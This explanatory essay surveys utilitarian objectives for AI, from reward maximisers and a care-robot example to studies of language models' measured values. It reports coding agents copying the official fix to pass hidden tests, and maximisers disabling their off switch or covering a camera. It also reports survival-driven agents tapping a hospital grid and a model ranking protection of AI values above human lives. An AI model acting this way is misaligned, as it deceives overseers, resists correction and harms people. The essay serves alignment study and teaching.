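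Some evidence comes from language models. Developers often train them against a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Gao and colleagues found that answer quality first rose and then fell as this training continued. Independent normal errors can't explain this fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation produces kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data and that it rates unreliably. However, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, Gao and colleagues measured "true" quality with another reward model instead of asking people. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, though they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

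### Copying the answer

AI coding agents are a clear example of trained agents exploiting their scores. Developers train these agents on repairs that programmers made to public software. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually copy the whole project, reset it to the version before the repair, and reward the agent if its work passes hidden tests. Some agents search the copy for the official repair instead of working one out.

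Researchers call this reward hacking: earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. The survey calls this result only suggestive because it covers one family of models. But the increase is unsurprising, since training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including cheating.

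### A maximiser with unlimited power

A coding agent that copies a repair does limited damage. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask what a much more powerful maximiser would do. They imagine a "Golem Genie", named after a creature in Jewish folklore that follows orders exactly. The genie can reshape the universe and will enforce whatever moral principles it receives, literally and for ever.

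| What it maximises | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | Fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience |
| Absence of human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfied human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground |

The last plan may be easier than building a utopia, because people's preferences are inconsistent and satisfying one person often frustrates another. Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that adding rules would help, since a machine this capable would find ways around them.

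A machine this intelligent would probably know that its designers never meant this, as critics often object, but its utility function scores pleasure, not their intentions. A committed hedonist can instead accept the first outcome and say that a universe of bliss looks empty only to people who have never felt anything like it. Most people find that hard to believe, but the argument does rely on their reaction. Muehlhauser and Helm call their examples "intuition pumps" and concede that they haven't shown that every theory fails. They don't examine rule utilitarianism or prioritarianism, for instance. They suggest having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further, but they leave open whose values it should start from.

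*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. It compares two robots. One moves its joints at random, so it falls over and lies there, useless but safe. The other is superintelligent and maximises a score unrelated to human values. It would rearrange the world into whatever scores highest, which would probably look nothing like the world we know. If a designer tells a very capable agent too little about what people value, the result is something close to the second robot.

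Under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes provably leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Preventing this with a better objective would require more information about what people want than is practical to collect. The proof assumes that competently pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want turns out much worse than acting at random, which is plausible for a superintelligence but not for a robot that can only dispense pills.

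### Theories that agree until the agent is powerful

Even similar theories can lead to very different worlds. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) discuss the "free variables" of consequentialism in *Which consequentialism?*. These are the details on which people's intuitions conflict, such as how to value each degree of pleasure and how to combine different people's welfare.

Suppose an agent has a million units of resources, and a person with r units has a welfare of √r − 1. In a home with three residents, the agent should give each an equal share, whether it maximises total or average welfare. But if it can also decide how many people exist, the total is highest with 250,000 people who have 4 units each, while the average is highest with one person who has everything. If the welfare formula changes slightly to √r − 1.1, the total is highest with about 207,000 people, but the agent should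 still divide resources equally among the three residents.

Machines given different consequentialist theories might disagree about everyday cases, even though human consequentialists mostly agree about them. Shulman and colleagues, as summarised in LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, cite psychological research suggesting that people reach most moral verdicts by intuition and use theories to justify them afterwards. They argue that people with different theories may therefore agree because they share intuitions, which a machine with only a theory would lack.

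### Limited machines

The obvious reply is that most machines will never have this much power. In a companion paper, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), the same team lists assumptions that machine ethics usually makes:

- Machines cannot alter their own design.
- Humans are more powerful than the machines.
- Designers can test a machine in conditions like those in which it will work.
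- Designers improve machines gradually, with many chances to supervise them.

They argue that these assumptions may fail for a superintelligence but describe the near future well. All four hold for the care robot, which can hide Ben's walking frame but can't redesign his brain. Marklund and colleagues also support this reply by proving that limiting an agent's abilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

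This seems a good defence of a home robot or a planner for self-driving cars. It is weaker for general-purpose agents whose abilities keep growing, because nobody knows in advance when the score will stop tracking welfare. Maier, Maier and David (2025) therefore argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* for limiting how far developers optimise such systems. They think it plausible that strong optimisation makes things worse by default, but Kwa and colleagues' results show that much depends on the errors in the score. Smaller failures can also happen in a narrow domain, as when Ben ends up on the floor even though the alarm robot operates in only one building.

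### Covering the camera

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with its own sensors. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device that can replace what the agent's sensors report. An agent that maximises reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward. They considered four kinds of agent, and only the knowledge-seeking one had no reason to use the box.

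Suppose the care robot gets a point for each minute its camera shows Ben safely in his chair. On a typical day it gets 57 points an hour, but it would get 60 if it taped a photograph of Ben in his chair over the lens.

Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over a model of the world instead of over observations. The robot first uses its observations to learn a model that includes things it can't currently see, then calculates utility from the model's state. The model includes Ben, the camera and the photograph, so it predicts that Ben will still fall when the lens is covered and that the robot will be slower to notice. If that leaves him safe for only 54 minutes an hour, covering the lens scores 54 instead of 57, so the robot leaves the camera alone. It also has a reason to keep the lens clean, since better information helps it protect Ben.

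The remedy works only if the designer can identify Ben within a model that the robot has learned. Another problem is that a robot that learns its values from people, as Hibbard recommends, could change those people to make them easier to please. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that people the robot has changed don't have the final say over whether the change was good.

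Model-based utility doesn't answer Muehlhauser and Helm's argument, which they explicitly say concerns machines that value states of the world rather than a reward signal. Model-based utility stops the robot from deceiving itself about Ben, but if the designer has described Ben's welfare wrongly, the robot will pursue the wrong description more effectively.

### The off switch

People can turn off a robot that misbehaves, unless it stops them. The care robot can't answer alarms while it is off, so if it maximises the number of alarms it answers, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. A maximiser with almost any goal has this reason, even if it doesn't fear death. A robot that maximised true welfare would also have it whenever it expected to do more good by staying on.

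Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot's uncertainty about what people want can change this. Suppose a robot is considering an act worth +10 to a human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows the act's actual value and can switch the robot off before it acts.

| Robot's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act without giving the human a chance to intervene | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
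| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

The robot does best by letting the human decide, because she blocks the act only when it would do harm. If the act has utility u, leaving the decision to her has expected utility E[max(u, 0)], which is at least as high as the expected utility of acting, E[u], or of switching itself off, 0. The same reasoning favors asking first in "cake or death".

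The result depends on the human making good decisions. If she makes the wrong one with probability e, letting her decide is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should let her decide only if she errs less than a third of the time. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the act is good, acting is worth 9.7 and letting her decide is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot should override her if she errs more than about 2% of the time.

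If the robot is completely certain, it gains nothing by letting even a perfect human decide, so the slightest delay is enough to make it act alone. This is dangerous if the robot is wrong. If its designers forgot to include the −20 as a possibility, it will treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. It might also manipulate her decision, just as a robot that learns its values from people can steer their answers. The result also assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the human's utility, whereas a robot that only counts alarms gives no weight to whether she would object.

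### No preference about when to stop

Thornley, who denied that a capable agent must be able to rank every pair of options, proposes training an agent to have preferences only between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time. This approach doesn't rely on the robot's doubts. If the robot will run until 3 pm, it prefers helping Ben to ignoring him, but it has no preference between running until 3 pm and running until 6 pm. Thornley adds that when the robot doesn't know how long it will run, it should never pick an option that is worse than another for every possible running time.

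Suppose the robot can spend a few minutes disabling its off switch. That would raise its chance of running until 6 pm from 50% to 90%, but the robot would have less time to help people.

| Choice | Welfare if it runs until 3 pm | Welfare if it runs until 6 pm | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 6 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Disable the switch | 5 | 14 | 13.1 |

A maximiser disables the switch. Thornley's agent does not, because leaving it alone gives a better result in both the shorter run (6 rather than 5) and the longer run (15 rather than 14). It doesn't consider that disabling the switch would make the longer run more likely.

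In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents. Simulated agents collected coins on small grids and could make a round longer by pressing a button that postponed their shutdown. They played rounds in series, and the reward for collecting coins shrank each time an agent chose a round length it had already chosen in that series. If the reward shrinks by 10% each time, for example, the third short round earns 81% as much as the first. The best policy is therefore to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as possible for each length. The agents learned to do roughly this, while agents with an ordinary reward usually settled on one length.

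This is encouraging but limited evidence. The trained agents still postponed shutdown in some rounds, because they showed their lack of preference by choosing at random. The test didn't establish that they would refuse to accept a worse outcome to postpone shutdown, which is what matters for the off switch. Capable agents in complicated environments may also learn something different from the same training.

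The agent's indifference to staying on also has a drawback. If charging its battery takes time away from the residents, it may skip charging and run out of power while Ben is on the floor. A designer could try to limit this by counting only a press of the switch as a shutdown. Either way, the agent is no longer a strict utilitarian, because it does not prefer the afternoon in which it helps more people.

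### Choosing at random from the good options

Another approach keeps the score but pursues it less aggressively. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts from a set of actions its designers trust, such as those a good nurse might take. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. Unlike a satisficer such as HedonMed, it rarely does anything the nurse would almost never do.

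Suppose one in 10,000 of the nurse's possible actions would be disasters that score very highly. A maximiser picks one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 1,000, because disasters are at most ten times as common in the top tenth of actions as in the whole set. In general, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent picked from the whole set at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar setting, in which designers have a trusted range of options and are confident that the average error within it is small.

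A quantilizer gives up some welfare for this safety. In the earlier example with normal errors, picking at random from the top tenth gives an average welfare of about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000 options. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a cure that no nurse would think of. Over 1,000 decisions, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster per decision grows to about 63%, compared with about 10% for choosing at random from the whole set. Making q smaller brings the agent closer to a maximiser, and with heavy-tailed errors Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that the extra selectivity eventually gains nothing. Quantilizing therefore seems best for agents that make a few important choices among familiar options.

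### Scoring the act and the onlooker

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, would change what the function scores. Classical utilitarianism uses U(s′), which depends only on the resulting state s′. Their "augmented utilitarianism" uses

Uₓ(s, a, s′)

where x is a person judging the whole change, from the starting state s through the action a to the result. The score depends on x's feelings, surroundings and memories. They draw on a psychological theory that people judge an act wrong when they perceive someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. Society would update the functions at regular intervals, much as it holds elections.

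This deals well with the robot nanny, because people can give a very low score to pushing a baby into a lake, whatever happens next. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) claims that the framework "directly alleviates" perverse instantiation, where a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its designers would hate. For example, people today would give a low score to a plan to rewire their brains, even if it would leave them satisfied.

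But people can only score what someone shows them. Aliman and Kester imagine people rating films or virtual-reality simulations of possible changes, and admit that this simple version would not scale. A practical version would have to estimate most of the scores, and a powerful maximiser would then favour changes that the estimates overrate. The framework also describes people's moral intuitions without assessing them, so the utility function can reproduce people's prejudices.

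Aliman and Kester add that the impossibility theorems about populations don't apply to functions of this kind. That may be true, because people can approve of a change from A to B without holding a fixed ranking of B above A. But they can then also approve of every step in Eckersley's cycle, and an agent that maximised their approval could change the population four times and end up with the original one.

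## Language models: measured utilities and utilitarian judgments

In the examples so far, a designer wrote the utility function, or at least the reward, and could look up what it contained. Nobody can do that with today's leading AI agents, which run on language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then are trained further on feedback that rewards good answers and finished tasks but does not measure welfare. If such a model controlled a care home's robot, no line of code would specify how much Ben's fall counts against Ann's lunch. Researchers have to infer such figures from the model's choices.

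### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models from 2023 and 2024 which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs were drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, the team asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

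They then assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both variances are 0.5 and the averages are equal, the model picks x half the time. If x's average is 1 higher, it picks x 84% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 98%. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best match the recorded choices.

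The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

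Consistent preferences were not necessarily benevolent, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would suggest. The team fitted a curve for each kind of life, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates between them. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American lives, and one atheist about as highly as ten Christians. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas involving protected attributes such as race or gender. Every model showed significant biases, though they differed in whom they favoured.

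The factor of ten is a rough estimate, because a modest error in the fitted utilities can halve or double the exchange rate. If a is 1 for both nationalities, the rate is e raised to the difference between their b values. A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of 10, and a difference of 1.6 gives a rate of 5.

The curve's logarithmic shape is also a reason not to call these models utilitarian. For a utilitarian, saving 100 similar lives is ten times as good as saving 10, but on a logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10. If the model maximized expected utility, it would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100, although the gamble saves 50.5 on average. GPT-4o's utilities would therefore not be utilitarian even if it valued every nationality equally.

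### How stable are the numbers?

Models sometimes choose an option because of where it appears in the question. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because the model always took the money when offered $10,000 and always took the car when offered $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns such cases into a 50–50 split. The team also varied the language, punctuation, question phrasing and option labels, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed.

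Oh and Demberg (2025) found models' answers to be less stable. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, they re-examined earlier studies of models' moral views, and relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the results. They conclude that those studies' findings do not hold. Their criticism applies less to *Utility Engineering*, which tested changes of this kind and corrected for order.

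A more serious challenge is that a model's preferences can change with the task it is doing when asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The overall order was largely stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The models still preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and rankings were least stable for outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model's own survival.

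Exchange rates varied more, and for the median pair of outcomes the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

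Some of this movement may be an artefact. Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as one fitted utility divided by another, so if the second is close to zero, a tiny shift in it changes the ratio a lot. A model writing a Reddit post may also be guessing what a Reddit user would say, and the study doesn't separate such guesses from a change in the model's own preferences. If the robot's willingness to leave Ann depends on whether a nurse asked for a plan or a newsletter, the care home has a problem whatever the cause.

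*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) therefore recommends treating a model's values as a probability distribution that changes with the model's surroundings, more like the opinions of a population than those of one person.

### Preferences that don't motivate

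Even a stable ranking might not influence what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome near the top in some cases and near the bottom in others.

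A panel of other models compared the results without seeing what was at stake. Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tested models could do better, since telling them how important a good performance was raised the win rate to 76.8%. They did worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, winning 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

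An agent maximising the measured utilities would have put more effort into saving the lives it ranked highest. The result is strong evidence against treating these rankings as goals in the sense that worried Muehlhauser and Helm. It is weaker evidence about decisions where the model chooses the outcome directly. A model that doesn't write better essays to save Japanese lives could still put Japanese patients first when a hospital asks it to sort a waiting list.

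### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Penn State University and presented at a conference in June 2026, examines that kind of decision. The team gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney, and compared the models' answers with those of people in earlier studies.

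When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less when the patients differed in how many dependents they had. People favoured the patient with more family members to support, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. A utilitarian should agree with the people, because the dependents' welfare counts too.

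The models also combined the traits differently from people. In one experiment, 289 people and 30 runs of each model compared eight patients who varied in age, drinking and general health. People usually put age first but would choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Strict rankings like these cause the trouble in the stairs example. A utilitarian would give neither age nor drinking absolute priority, because each matters only so far as it affects how much good the kidney does.

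In harder cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and less to how long a patient had waited, which is closer to counting quality-adjusted life years. But for many models, no other considerations outweighed a patient's criminal record, which is more obviously relevant to how much the patient deserves the kidney than to how much they would benefit from it.

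The other main finding was that the models were less indecisive than people. On the first set of choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, while individual models departed from their usual answer only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets many different people against one model asked many times. The researchers defend it by arguing that a hospital would use one model repeatedly. A fairer test added an option to flip a coin. People chose it fairly often and the models hardly ever did, even after the researchers reworded it as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

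*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a university news report, quotes Hosseini as suggesting that people may flip the coin because they don't want to accept agency. If so, a utilitarian would not want machines to imitate them, since a coin is the right method only when the patients' claims are equal. A model's confidence is a fault if it hides from the doctor uncertainty about which patient would benefit more.

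Training on 3,960 human decisions raised one model's accuracy at predicting other choices by the same people from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree with no knowledge of language did just as well. The retrained models started flipping coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice.

### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from a failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this bias is stronger in language models than in people. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. An early version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3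 and Claude 3. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they usually recommended doing nothing when breaking a rule would do more good.

A second study, with 490 people, found the same bias. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o were biased toward answering "no", however Cheung and colleagues worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether the robot should leave Ann on the stairs and when asked whether it should stay with her.

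The biases can be hard to tell apart, so *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) reverses the outcome of inaction. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer if you ask. In the other, the friend is about to do it and you can intervene. If you answer "no" both times, the deer survives in pain in the first version and dies in the second. The study counts how often models answered "no" to both versions across 218 dilemmas. The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

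| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12) | 29.8% (27) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8) | 11.0% (70) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9) | 16.5% (27) |

Larger models did better within each family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of all, 6.3%, but in 22.7% of dilemmas it made the opposite mistake and recommended action both times. These rates overstate how common the bias is in general, because the researchers picked dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random selection.

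A non-utilitarian could defend answering "no" twice by arguing that ordering a death is worse than allowing one and that it isn't your place to overrule the friend, but a utilitarian could not, because both versions offer the same two outcomes. Prompts that asked the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but sometimes made models more likely to recommend action in both versions instead.

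### Several models together

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion changes language models' moral judgments, because companies increasingly run models in teams. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to harm someone for the greater good. Each model gave ratings alone, then again after up to six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three copies of itself.

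Groups of models rated the sacrifice as more acceptable than single models did, but only in dilemmas where the agent does the harm directly, such as pushing a man to his death to save five others. In those dilemmas, a group's odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times a single model's. Ratings did not change significantly when the agent diverted a threat by pulling a switch. All six models shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

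Whether this makes the groups more utilitarian depends on whether they also became more impartial. Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartial concern rose when they pooled the models. Their estimates for each model suggest otherwise, because impartial concern fell in five of the six, while willingness to do harm rose in five. Groups of Llama 3.3 even became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall results. A group that becomes more willing to do harm, but no more concerned about strangers, has moved towards only the part of utilitarianism that people distrust most in an adviser.

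Human groups show a similar shift, which earlier research traced to greater attention to consequences, but the cause in language models is unclear. The study tested only groups made up of copies of one model, so no member had a different starting view from which to object.

### Acting instead of answering

A model that gives good answers may still behave badly when it has something to lose. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation, DECIDE-SIM, in which four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They can draw from a shared battery, give power to each other, or tap a city grid for 10 units at a time. The instructions warn that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it harms people and is a major ethical violation.

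In the hardest version, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive. The battery holds 10 units, exactly their combined shortfall, so all four survive if each takes 2.5. In the two easier versions, every agent already has more than it needs. Tapping the grid then gains nothing that matters, so a utilitarian would judge it wrong if it caused any harm.

The team tested 11 models, all now well behind the leading ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never drew power from the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B drew from it an average of 19.7 times per game when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. In the scarce version, the group therefore took over 300 units from hospitals and homes to cover a shortage of 10 units, which the battery could have covered. Hardly any model shared power. Even the well-behaved agents did badly by a utilitarian standard, because only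 about half of them survived a shortage that sharing would have solved.

The instructions also told the agents that their primary goal was to survive, so the results show how models resolve a conflict between an order and a warning, not what they would do without an assigned goal. Some agents may also have treated the scenario as a game. Still, the warning was very clear, and companies that deploy agents usually give them a primary goal too.

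Mohammadi and Yavari then added feedback. After an agent tapped the grid, its next instructions included a statement that it felt guilty and wanted to put things right. When power was scarce, taps by Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 69% of turns to 15%. Mentioning guilt might explain some of the drop, so they also tested putting the same statements in the instructions from the start. Feedback worked much better for Qwen, with 6.9 taps per game compared with 20.8. For Gemini, the two methods differed little when power was scarce, but when power was plentiful, giving the statements from the start worked better, with 2.7 taps compared with 4.8. Some agents given the statements from the start planned to tap first and make amends later.

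### Training a model to be utilitarian

Developers could instead try to train a model to follow utilitarianism. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, using the utilitarian and norm-based (deontological) rewards from their earlier simulations. The model played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and received a reward after each move.

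The model learned strategies that fitted each reward. A version that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn this through moral training. Some of the strategies carried over to other simple two-player games not used in training. In many such games, co-operating also produces the highest total welfare, so these results don't show whether the model had learned to add up welfare or merely to co-operate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) sums up this line of research as finding that moral training encourages co-operation but can leave models more open to exploitation, as happened to Tennant's earlier utilitarian learners.

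A related method trains the model to copy correct answers instead of using rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computed the best moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma for a purely selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. The utility functions are used to compute the moves, and the model learns only the moves.

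*MoralReason* (2025) used written dilemmas instead of games and rewarded a model for reasoning in line with a chosen theory. On dilemmas unlike those in its training, the utilitarian version's score for agreement with utilitarianism rose from about 0.21 to 0.964. The deontological version's score rose from about the same level to only 0.657. Utilitarianism may be easier to teach because a dilemma usually states how many people each option would save, so the model only has to compare the numbers, which it couldn't do in a case like Ben's fall, where no number is given.

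Mazeika and colleagues wanted to replace a model's values with those of the public. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly of characters drawn from census data, with six members voting on each question, and trained a small Llama model on the results. This reduced the Llama model's political bias, including on questions not used in training. However, the method aligned it with another model's simulation of American opinion, not with the votes of real citizens.

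### What the laboratories ask for

The developers of the leading models decide what those models are meant to value, and two of these developers have published long statements on the subject.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies mainly on judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the harms and benefits of its actions, including how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. A utilitarian would consider many of the same factors. But Claude is also supposed to give great weight to honesty, to the point of avoiding white lies, and to treat ethics as an open question instead of applying one theory. While humans can't yet verify an AI's values, Claude should prioritize not undermining their oversight over its other ethical views.

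Claude does not weigh a few hard constraints against other considerations. For example, it must never help anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever the argument for doing so. These constraints act as a filter, but Anthropic avoids two of the problems that filters had in the stairs example. The constraints limit what Claude does and don't give it goals to promote, so Claude shouldn't break one now to prevent more breaches later. They also can't conflict, because refusing to act satisfies all of them at once. The drawback is that refusing is sometimes the worst thing to do, which would especially concern a utilitarian if the model already leans towards inaction.

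OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in late 2025, relies more on authority. It ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, then instructions from the developer who builds a product, then instructions from the user. The model is supposed to consider consequences when it interprets instructions, decides how to handle a risky request or limits the side effects of a task. But it is not supposed to adopt goals of its own, and specifically not to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs it to.

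In the care home, a model following the Spec would go to Ben because answering alarms is part of its job. A model following the constitution could also go because he may be hurt. This difference would show only if the home's instructions had a gap. If Ben shouted for help but didn't press his alarm, both models should still go, and the one following the Spec should do so because the home would plainly want it to.

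A utilitarian might instruct a model not to try to benefit humanity, even though that instruction sounds like a rejection of utilitarianism. The same model runs in millions of conversations at once, and the rate at which it trades one outcome for another can more than double depending on the kind of document it is writing. Letting it override instructions whenever it estimated that doing so would increase total welfare would probably do more harm than good. That argument weakens as the model's estimates improve. Anthropic says it expects to give Claude more independence as trust grows, but it hasn't said how accurate Claude's judgment would have to be.
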